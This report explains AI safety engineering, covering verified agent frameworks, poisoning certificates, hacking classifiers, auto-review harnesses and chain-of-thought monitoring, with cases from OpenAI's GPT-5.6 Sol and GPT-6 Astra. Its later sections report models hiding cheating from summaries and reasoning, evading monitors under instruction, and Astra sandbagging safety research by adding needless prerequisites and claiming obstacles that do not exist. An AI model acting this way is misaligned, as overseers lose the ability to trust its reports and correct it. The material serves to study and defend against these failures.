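Developers can design part of the system so that its properties can be proved, instead of trying to verify a finished model. One established technique is model checking, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes for agents built on language models. The developer lists the states the agent can be in, the actions that lead from one state to another, and facts about each state, such as whether the agent has permission. A program then searches for any sequence of actions that breaks a given rule. If it finds one, the developer gets a specific example of the failure.

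A probabilistic version calculates how likely a failure is. Suppose the coding agent attempts an unauthorized login in one action out of 1,000, and a filter stops 99% of these attempts. The chance that one gets through is then 1 in 100,000 per action, or about 1% over a session of 1,000 actions. The arithmetic is exact, but the developer has to estimate the attempt rate from tests, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over into the result. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance per session rises to about 9.5%.

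Moon and Varshney assume that the model may request any action, however harmful, and prove that the software around it carries out only permitted ones, so they don't need to estimate the model's behaviour. They applied this method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

Their proof has two parts. The first shows that a simple abstract version of the software cannot break the policy, whatever actions the model requests. The second shows that each step of the real software corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract version. If the two start in matching states and every step preserves the match, the policy holds for any number of steps. The researchers checked the proof with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because they needed a proof for only one program and could choose a simple one.

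A framework like this could guarantee that the coding agent never writes outside its repository, even if alignment training had failed completely. But the guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have, including the effects of any scripts it may run, goes through the verified software. It also depends on the policy being correct and on the operating system and hardware working properly. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a security flaw that went unnoticed in Linux for nearly a decade.

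The proof covers actions, not whether what the model writes is true or honest, so it would not have addressed the incomplete reporting that helped persuade OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The coding agent could also write a damaging bug inside its own repository without breaking the policy. Moon and Varshney presented the work at a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and believe it is the first proof of this kind for an agent framework.

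### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

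This approach could in principle cover harms that a list of permitted actions misses. For the coding agent, the world model might describe how a change to the payments program affects customers' accounts, and the specification might forbid charging anyone twice. The verifier would then reject a change that stays inside the repository but causes double charges.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists several ways to pursue mathematical guarantees. Researchers could extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and verify the code. This might work for a skill like steering a rocket, but an AI system may also have skills that nobody can write down exactly, such as the human ability to recognize one's mother's face. Researchers could also build large systems from smaller verified parts, starting with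 the hardware. The agenda acknowledges that reliable models of the world are still hard to build.

The most important criticism is that a proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. Suppose the model treats the coding agent's test server as isolated, but an engineer connects it to the live payments system. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer protects customers. Großmann gives an example in which the missing fact may not exist yet. An AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous.

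In response, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning the world model from experience and measuring its error. That would be an improvement, but errors add up over long tasks. If the model's probabilities can be off by ε at each step, its estimate of the chance of failure over *H* steps can be off by as much as *H* × ε. To keep this error below 1 in 100,000 over a session of 1,000 steps, ε would have to be at most 1 in 100 million. By the 3/*n* bound, ruling out even one type of prediction error at that rate would take about 300 million observations without a mistake. The measurement would also apply only to conditions like those in which the developer made it.

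### What a certificate looks like today

Researchers can already certify some narrower properties of language models. One is robustness to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training examples to change a model's behaviour. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), a preprint, gives guarantees about how many examples the attacker would have to alter.

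The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a copy of the model on each, and lets the copies vote on the output. Each altered example can affect only one copy. Suppose 20 copies vote on which tool an agent should use, and the database tool beats the email tool by 15 votes to 5. An attacker who alters four examples can switch at most four votes, so the database tool still wins by at least 11 to 9. In general, if the winner leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes, *k* altered examples cannot change the result.

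Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the output does not change at all, while validity means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee, because a harmless change in wording doesn't violate it.

In their largest test, they trained 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters to choose the right tool, using 50,000 examples. In the median case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. Running the copies one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

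They also certified models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that had learned from human preferences, using 20 copies of each. With nine altered examples, their best stability method guaranteed that the first token would stay the same for 42% to 62% of prompts. On average, the guarantee covered only about the first token of the answer. Validity did better, guaranteeing that an attacker who had to use the same nine alterations against 100 prompts at once would fail to produce the first token of the harmful answer on at least 92% of them.

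These are real certificates, because they hold for any tampering within the stated limit, including kinds that nobody has thought of. But they cover only the data used in this final stage of training, not the pretraining data, and they do not protect against prompts written to mislead the finished model. The developer also has to calculate the guarantee separately for each prompt or group of prompts.

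A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate shows only that a limited amount of tampering would not change it. The 500 copies chose the correct tool only 67% of the time. The certificate does not help when unaltered training data lead to bad behavior. In Anthropic's 2025 reward-hacking study, the model became misaligned after its training environments rewarded it for cheating. A certificate against poisoning would not have detected this, because no attacker had altered the data.

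## How do hacking classifiers and other blocking safeguards work?

A developer that cannot certify a model can still check the model's work as it runs and block whatever looks harmful. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts prompts, answers, actions or activations into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Most classifiers are trained models and make mistakes, so their value depends on how often they miss harmful cases and how often they flag harmless ones.

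### Two kinds of hacking

"Hacking classifier" can mean a detector of computer intrusion or of reward hacking. The coding agent commits an intrusion if it logs in to the other team's database with a colleague's password. The agent is reward hacking if it writes code that returns the expected test answer but leaves the payments program broken, even if it uses only systems it is allowed to use.

| | Intrusion classifier | Reward-hacking classifier |
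|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Breaking into computer systems, or help with doing so | Credit earned without doing the task as intended |
| Main use | Products, and increasingly training runs | Training and evaluation |
| Reads | Prompts, answers, actions or activations | The record of an attempt, including code and commands |
| After an alarm | The software blocks the answer or stops the run | The attempt earns no reward or does not count towards the score |

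A classifier that reads the agent's commands, unlike a filter on requests, can block intrusions caused by misalignment as well as misuse, because the commands may look the same whether a customer asked for them or the agent chose them.

One run can involve both kinds of hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes cheating that AISI observed in its cyber evaluations. On one impossible task, the model ran code on an external service, apparently to score well on the test, and set off an ordinary security alert in AISI's own infrastructure.

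### Detecting reward hacking

A developer can build a reward-hacking classifier by labeling past attempts as honest or cheating and training a model to predict the labels. The developer can also give an existing language model a written description of what counts as cheating and have it classify attempts. OpenAI uses a language model as the judge in PostTrainBench Lite, a test that gives an agent five hours to improve a small model's score on a benchmark. The agent could cheat by training the small model on the data used to score it. The judge checks for invalid strategies like this, and any attempt it classifies as cheating receives a reward of zero.

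A hacking classifier can miss many cases of cheating if it reads only the model's summaries of its work. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI, Sol often played down its cheating or left it out when it summarized its work for the user, while it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning.

Even so, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the graders that set rewards, which limits how developers can use a reward-hacking classifier. They can use one that reads the chain of thought to find and repair badly designed tasks. But if the classifier's verdict changes the reward, it should rely on the code, commands and results instead, where some cheating is harder to recognize.

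Evaluators need these classifiers too. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. METR found so much cheating that it did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's abilities.

### Classifiers that read activations

Developers train intrusion classifiers on labelled examples too. Traditional ones read the text of a conversation, while others read the model's activations. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added the second kind to the two larger models, Sol and Terra, but not to the smallest, Luna.

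A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes activations, turns them into a probability for every possible next token, and picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. An activation classifier computes a score from some of the activations. The simplest version, a linear probe, would raise an alarm whenever its score passed a threshold, such as 0.9.

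The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. If the activation vector contains 10,000 numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 100 billion multiplications, or ten million times as many.

In higher-risk cases, OpenAI's products stop sending text to the user if the model's activations suggest that it may be about to write something harmful. A separate check then examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes.

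All conversations also go through a two-stage scan. Fast classifiers first check whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI thinks protection against severe misuse is most likely to be needed. If any of them flags the content, a slower model called a safety reasoner assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For Sol and Terra, some of the fast classifiers also read activations.

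By August, OpenAI was also using activation classifiers on models that were still in development. OpenAI says the classifiers "run at every sampled token" in the training and evaluation runs it monitors, and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning in more detail. OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

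OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If the activation classifiers use as little compute as linear probes, the investigators must account for nearly all of the increase.

GPT-6 Astra launched in September with the same product system, but OpenAI had to train and tune the model's activation classifiers separately, because the same idea can produce different activation patterns in different models. A classifier that reads text can carry over to a new release with fewer changes.

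According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened the system around the model for GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model's own behaviour for Astra. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests run without the production classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also expanded the context its monitoring covers for high-risk users, since a person can spread a harmful project over several conversations that each look harmless.

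### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A rise in blocked activity could mean that the safeguards catch more attacks, interrupt more legitimate work, or both. Three measures help separate these possibilities:

- Recall is the share of bad runs that the classifier flags.
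- The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are actually bad.

Precision depends on how common bad runs are as well as on the classifier. If a fraction *p* of all runs are bad, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose customers start a million runs and 100 of them are bad. A fast classifier with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate flags 95 of the bad runs and about 5,000 of the harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the runs it flags are bad, even though it classifies more than 99% of all runs correctly.

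Now suppose a slower reviewer examines every flagged run, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It keeps 90% of the 95 true alarms and 1% of the 5,000 false ones:

| | Bad runs flagged, out of 100 | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Fast classifier and reviewer | 85.5 | about 50 | 63% |

The developer gives up about ten percentage points of recall but avoids almost all the false alarms. The reviewer can also be expensive, because it checks only about one run in 200. Even if it cost 100 times as much per run as the fast classifier, it would raise the total cost by only about half.

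These figures are based on the assumption that the two classifiers err independently, which may not be true. Both might wrongly flag a security engineer's report on a break-in, for example, because it contains the same vocabulary as an attack. If the reviewer repeated a fifth of the fast classifier's false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and precision would drop to about 8%.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that misses can be strongly related. It tested the complete system on difficult examples that experts had checked, and reported how often it caught bad cases from the prompt, from the model's output and overall:

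| | Recall from prompts | Recall from outputs | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either its prompt or its output triggered the system. This is consistent with overall recall being higher than recall for prompts or outputs alone. For cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as outputs raised recall by less than one percentage point. When the system missed a case in the output, it almost always missed it in the prompt too.

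These results are from hard cases, including borderline ones, so recall on ordinary attacks could be higher. OpenAI did not give a false positive rate with them, so readers cannot calculate the precision.

Developers can try to make their safeguards' errors less alike. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, to "decorrelate" the two safeguards. Developers can also combine classifiers to favour either recall or precision. OpenAI sends content to the safety reasoner if any fast classifier flags it, which raises recall. It blocks the response only if the reasoner also flags the content, which raises precision.

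Reward hacking can be much more common than attacks by customers, so a classifier that detects it can have much higher precision. AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples. If 10% of a million training attempts involved cheating, a classifier with the same 95% recall and 0.5% false positive rate would raise 95,000 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones, for a precision of about 95%.

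False alarms also do less damage in training than in deployment. In training, a false alarm removes the reward from one honest attempt among many, while in deployment it stops a customer's work. But a classifier that always mistakes a legitimate programming technique for cheating would teach the model to avoid that technique.

### The price of catching more

A developer can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but this also raises the false positive rate. SecureBio, an outside tester, measured both for OpenAI's models with safeguards switched on, using one set of biology requests that the system should refuse and another that it should answer.

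| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

OpenAI published these rates, which include both refusals by the model and blocks by the surrounding system. Astra was much better at refusing harmful requests, but it refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. If one biology request in 100 were harmful, about 40% of Sol's refusals would be correct, compared with only about 15% of Astra's. Astra would still be the better choice if answering a harmful request were far worse than refusing a harmless one, which is reasonable to believe when the harm could involve a biological weapon.

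In cybersecurity, even a better classifier cannot fully separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI points out that attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge and techniques. For example, a company may want a demonstration that a flaw is real before it interrupts its business to fix it, and a criminal could use the same demonstration. The text of the request may not show who is asking.

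OpenAI therefore gives vetted defenders different rules. In one evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate a security flaw under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified users. Even under Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber work. Checking users' identities improves precision by adding information that is not in the text, but it also makes a stolen or dishonestly obtained account more valuable.

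A classifier is more likely to raise a false alarm during a long task. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in a million. If errors on different tokens were independent, a session of 100,000 harmless tokens would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, errors probably cluster, so fewer sessions would be affected. OpenAI warns users that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

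### Instructions to the model

A developer can also try to prevent a bad action before any classifier has to catch it. The simplest way is to use the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's messages and trains the model to prioritize. For example, the developer might instruct the coding agent to ask before using any account that the user has not mentioned.

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy of this kind, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. In simulated office work, the policy helped the older models much more than Astra:

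| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. But Astra without the policy did better overall than Sol with it, so training achieved more than the instructions did. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

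Developers can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas changing the model's habits requires more training. OpenAI says it uses a written confirmation policy partly because it can update the policy quickly. Customers who build on its models can also adapt the policy to their own products. Developers can later train a model to do what useful instructions told it to do. Earlier OpenAI models needed extra warnings in the prompt to avoid overwriting users' changes to files. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take the same care without those warnings, and Sol did only slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites.

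However, a system prompt works only if the model understands it, applies it to the situation and follows it. It therefore depends on the alignment training it is meant to support, and does not enforce anything itself.

### The harness and automatic review

The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, handles enforcement. It limits what the agent's account can do, determines when the agent must stop for approval, and can keep commands inside a sandbox.

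Some legitimate tasks need access that the sandbox does not allow. The coding agent may have to download a software library, for example. Asking the user every time would be slow, and a user who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, can instead use a protocol called Auto-review:

1. The agent requests a command that would run outside the sandbox.
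2. A separate model judges whether the command is safe.
3. If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the command.
4. If the reviewer objects, the harness blocks the command and sends the agent a message that explains the decision and tells it not to try anything substantially similar.

The final instruction matters because the agent can still write another command after one is blocked. An aligned agent would look for a safer method or report that it cannot continue, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not always do this.

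Automatic review works best when a single command reveals the problem. OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because the individual actions may not show where the run is heading. Developers therefore also need to monitor the full sequence of actions.

### What a successful block leaves unresolved

A classifier covers only the harms it was built to detect. OpenAI's two-stage scan checks for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content, so it would not flag a coding agent that truthfully described its new code but left out a known bug.

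Even within those areas, a determined person may get past the safeguards. AISI got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing that OpenAI had reported by launch.

These measures also protect only the runs that developers apply them to. According to OpenAI, the models in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident ran without its deployed cyber safeguards, system prompts or automatic review.

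A blocked attempt counts against a model's alignment as much as a successful one. If a classifier stops the coding agent from breaking into the database, the database is safe for the moment, but the agent still tried to break in. A developer that recorded only completed break-ins might conclude that the model had improved when only the classifier had. The developer should therefore count blocked attempts separately and use them to find out what training failed to correct.

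OpenAI accepts that its safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and says it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger them. As models got closer to that goal, a larger share of the alarms would be false. If better training reduced the bad runs in the example from 100 to 10, the two classifiers would let through only one or two instead of 14 or 15. But they would still flag about 50 harmless runs, so their precision would fall from 63% to about 15%. Investigators would have to take every alarm seriously even though about six in seven were false.

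## What does chain-of-thought monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

OpenAI tries to catch runs that go wrong gradually by using models that read the agent's chain of thought (CoT) as well as its commands. A log might show that the coding agent opened a file of passwords, and the CoT might show whether it was looking for a bug or for a way into the other team's database. Reading the CoT helps only if the agent writes down what matters, and GPT-6 Astra does so less reliably than its predecessor.

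### From alarm to pause

In August 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors training and evaluation runs in which a model uses tools:

1. The activation classifiers described earlier pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators search the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
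3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

Under the last rule, an alarm that nobody can explain is enough to stop a run. The teams do not have to prove that the agent did anything wrong, which would be hard to do in half an hour.

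The process is still slow compared with an agent. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 360 in the hour between the first concern and the pause, and that hour doesn't include the time before the system detects something. Monitoring can cut short an attack that takes days, but only permissions and sandboxes can stop an agent from deleting a database in its next command.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% extra compute, so if agents in a training run keep 1,000 processors busy, monitoring them takes about 200 more. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

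Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. In an earlier OpenAI system for a model that worked over long periods, the monitor paused the session and alerted the user, who could let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows best what they asked for, but may be impatient to see the work finished. In the system for training runs, safety or security staff make this decision alongside the researchers.

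OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the company's warning that the monitor can miss misaligned behaviour and that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes".

### Why a model's written reasoning is informative

A language model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row within one token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For hard problems, the chain of thought is therefore part of the computation, and a monitor that reads it sees some of that computation. Models also often write out their reasoning when they could solve the problem without doing so.

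The written reasoning can still be incomplete. A model can work some things out within its layers without writing them down, so even a model that has to write a lot can leave out something relevant. The coding agent might need to work out the address of the other team's database in writing, but it can represent the fact that it has no permission to use the database without writing that down.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reason is not the one that produced the behaviour. OpenAI tests for this by changing something in a prompt and checking whether the change affects the model's answers. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the change shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the change. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had trouble detecting the influence.

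Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic have also found that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

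Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure it, OpenAI has a model perform a task, then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. A grader supplies the correct answer. The question may be about whether a change in the prompt influenced the result, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or a property of the outcome, such as whether the model cheated.

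OpenAI scores the monitor's answers with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall, and the true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false positive rate. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, as does one that flags nothing. Accuracy is much more misleading, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if only one run in 100 is bad.

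The score does not measure how useful a monitor would be in practice. Suppose that 100 of a million runs are bad. A monitor with a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.5 would score 0.5. It would catch all 100 bad runs but raise about 500,000 false alarms, more than any company could investigate. A monitor with a TPR of 0.5 and a TNR of 1 would get the same score, but it would catch 50 bad runs and raise no false alarms.

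The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. In a test with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's honest runs sometimes looked suspicious to the monitor because its reasoning mentioned tricks that it later abandoned. The extra false alarms lowered Sol's score, although its reasoning was arguably more transparent.

### What happens when training grades the reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early evidence on chain-of-thought monitoring in March 2025. They used one language model to monitor another that was working on coding tasks. The monitor was far better at catching reward hacking when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. It worked even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

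They then used the monitor in training to penalize the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing the intention. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* summarizes the result as models becoming better at hiding their deception.

The formula for RL with a penalty on change, introduced earlier for the coding agent, shows how this can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose the agent faces a repair that it cannot finish within its permissions. It gets half a point for stopping and reporting the problem and a full point for a fake repair that passes the tests, but nothing if its reasoning admits that the repair is fake. With β = 0.2 and perfect optimization, training would change its behaviour as follows:

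| What the agent does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports the problem | 90% | 87.4% |
| Fakes the repair and admits it in its reasoning | 9% | 0.7% |
| Fakes the repair without admitting it | 1% | 11.8% |

Cheating would have risen from 10% to about 12.5% of attempts, but a developer who relied on the reasoning would think it had fallen by more than 90%. The penalty removed the incentive only for fake repairs that the agent described in its reasoning.

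In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several companies and research institutes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in a paper that developers should try to preserve the ability to monitor models' chains of thought. They called this ability fragile because developers could damage it, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks good or by adopting designs that let models do more of their thinking without writing it down. They recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

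The simplest precaution is to hide the reasoning from the graders that set rewards, which is OpenAI's policy. But a large company runs many training environments, and one software mistake can expose the reasoning to a grader. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during RL, and Anthropic reported a similar accident. Companies therefore need to check their training software as well as set a policy.

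OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, because an agent's messages to users and other agents do need grading, and habits the model learns there may carry over to its reasoning. Pachocki has suggested that this is one reason monitorability is falling, since modern models mix their reasoning with communication and tool use.

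### GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol using monitors that were given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths when the monitor had only the reasoning, and also when it had both, which is the setup OpenAI uses in practice.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often, and the gap narrowed when both models reasoned at length. Astra's wording was also sometimes less revealing. In the impossible coding tasks, it tended to describe a workaround as normal code organization, while Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI finds this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

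Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. Part of the gap was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers in two of the tests more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but the monitor's mistakes about Sol also contributed.

OpenAI and AISI also measured two abilities that could make monitoring less reliable. One is controllability, how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The other is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning.

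| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about its reasoning, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows an instruction about its reasoning | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, solved half the time without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

As recently as March 2026, an OpenAI-led study tested 13 models from several developers, and none controlled its reasoning in more than about 15.4% of cases, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. These scores are not strictly comparable with Astra's, because the tests used different ranges of chain-of-thought length, and short chains are easier to control than long ones. Astra's ability to control its reasoning also increased during RL training, which had not happened with OpenAI's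 previous models.

AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the last figure. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, though people could generally understand it. AISI did not test whether Astra can get past a monitor, and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

Outside evaluators often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs. A model can therefore be easier for its developer to monitor than for outside evaluators.

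OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave to test its monitors. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed far more than they had with Sol, particularly when the instructions also told the model to avoid detection. Monitors that could also see actions did much better. In a version of OpenAI's hacking test that told the model to attack a forbidden service, one such monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems during coding work, a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide long, complex reasoning inside unrelated text. That result is reassuring, although the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant maths.

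The larger gap is in misbehaviour that involves no incriminating action. An attack on a server looks suspicious in a log, but a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model made a mistake or chose to fail. Based on its tests, OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how often it would do it unprompted. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. The adversarial instructions matter when interpreting the evasion results, but they do not explain the lower scores in the ordinary monitorability tests, where OpenAI did not encourage the model to hide.

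thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. He notes that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's launch, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. A model with this design sends text through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. If a model has 100 layers and uses 50 of them twice, it carries out 150 steps per token instead of 100. It can therefore do more thinking between tokens, which a monitor that reads text cannot see.

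The report alarmed many safety researchers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a nonprofit that works on AI safety standards, said that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about Astra's successors than about Astra itself, because a company that found the technique useful could increase the number of loops until the model hardly needed to write down its reasoning.

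Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). He also thought OpenAI could do things to strengthen such monitoring.

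If Pachocki's figure is correct, Astra is far from a model that thinks entirely without words. But the figure doesn't show how much the technique contributed to the decline. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability specifically. Extra depth would more naturally affect what a model can do without writing, and OpenAI found that this ability and controllability have risen together. OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater general capability, including better pretraining.

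Outsiders cannot check either explanation, because OpenAI has not published the design. OpenAI could test them by training otherwise similar models with and without the extra loops and comparing their monitorability. It would be worse for monitoring if greater capability were the main cause, because developers can give up a design choice more easily than capability gains.

### Astra's covert underperformance in safety research

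The most informative failure of monitoring so far occurred during everyday work. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research. Researchers had noticed it adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

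OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before Astra's launch. One researcher had been using the model to build a test for sabotage. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly with another model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes these events and the experiment that followed.

OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. It measured how much of the work each model completed against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while GPT-5.6 Sol met essentially the same share in both.

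OpenAI then removed runs step by step to see what accounted for the difference:

| Runs that remained in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

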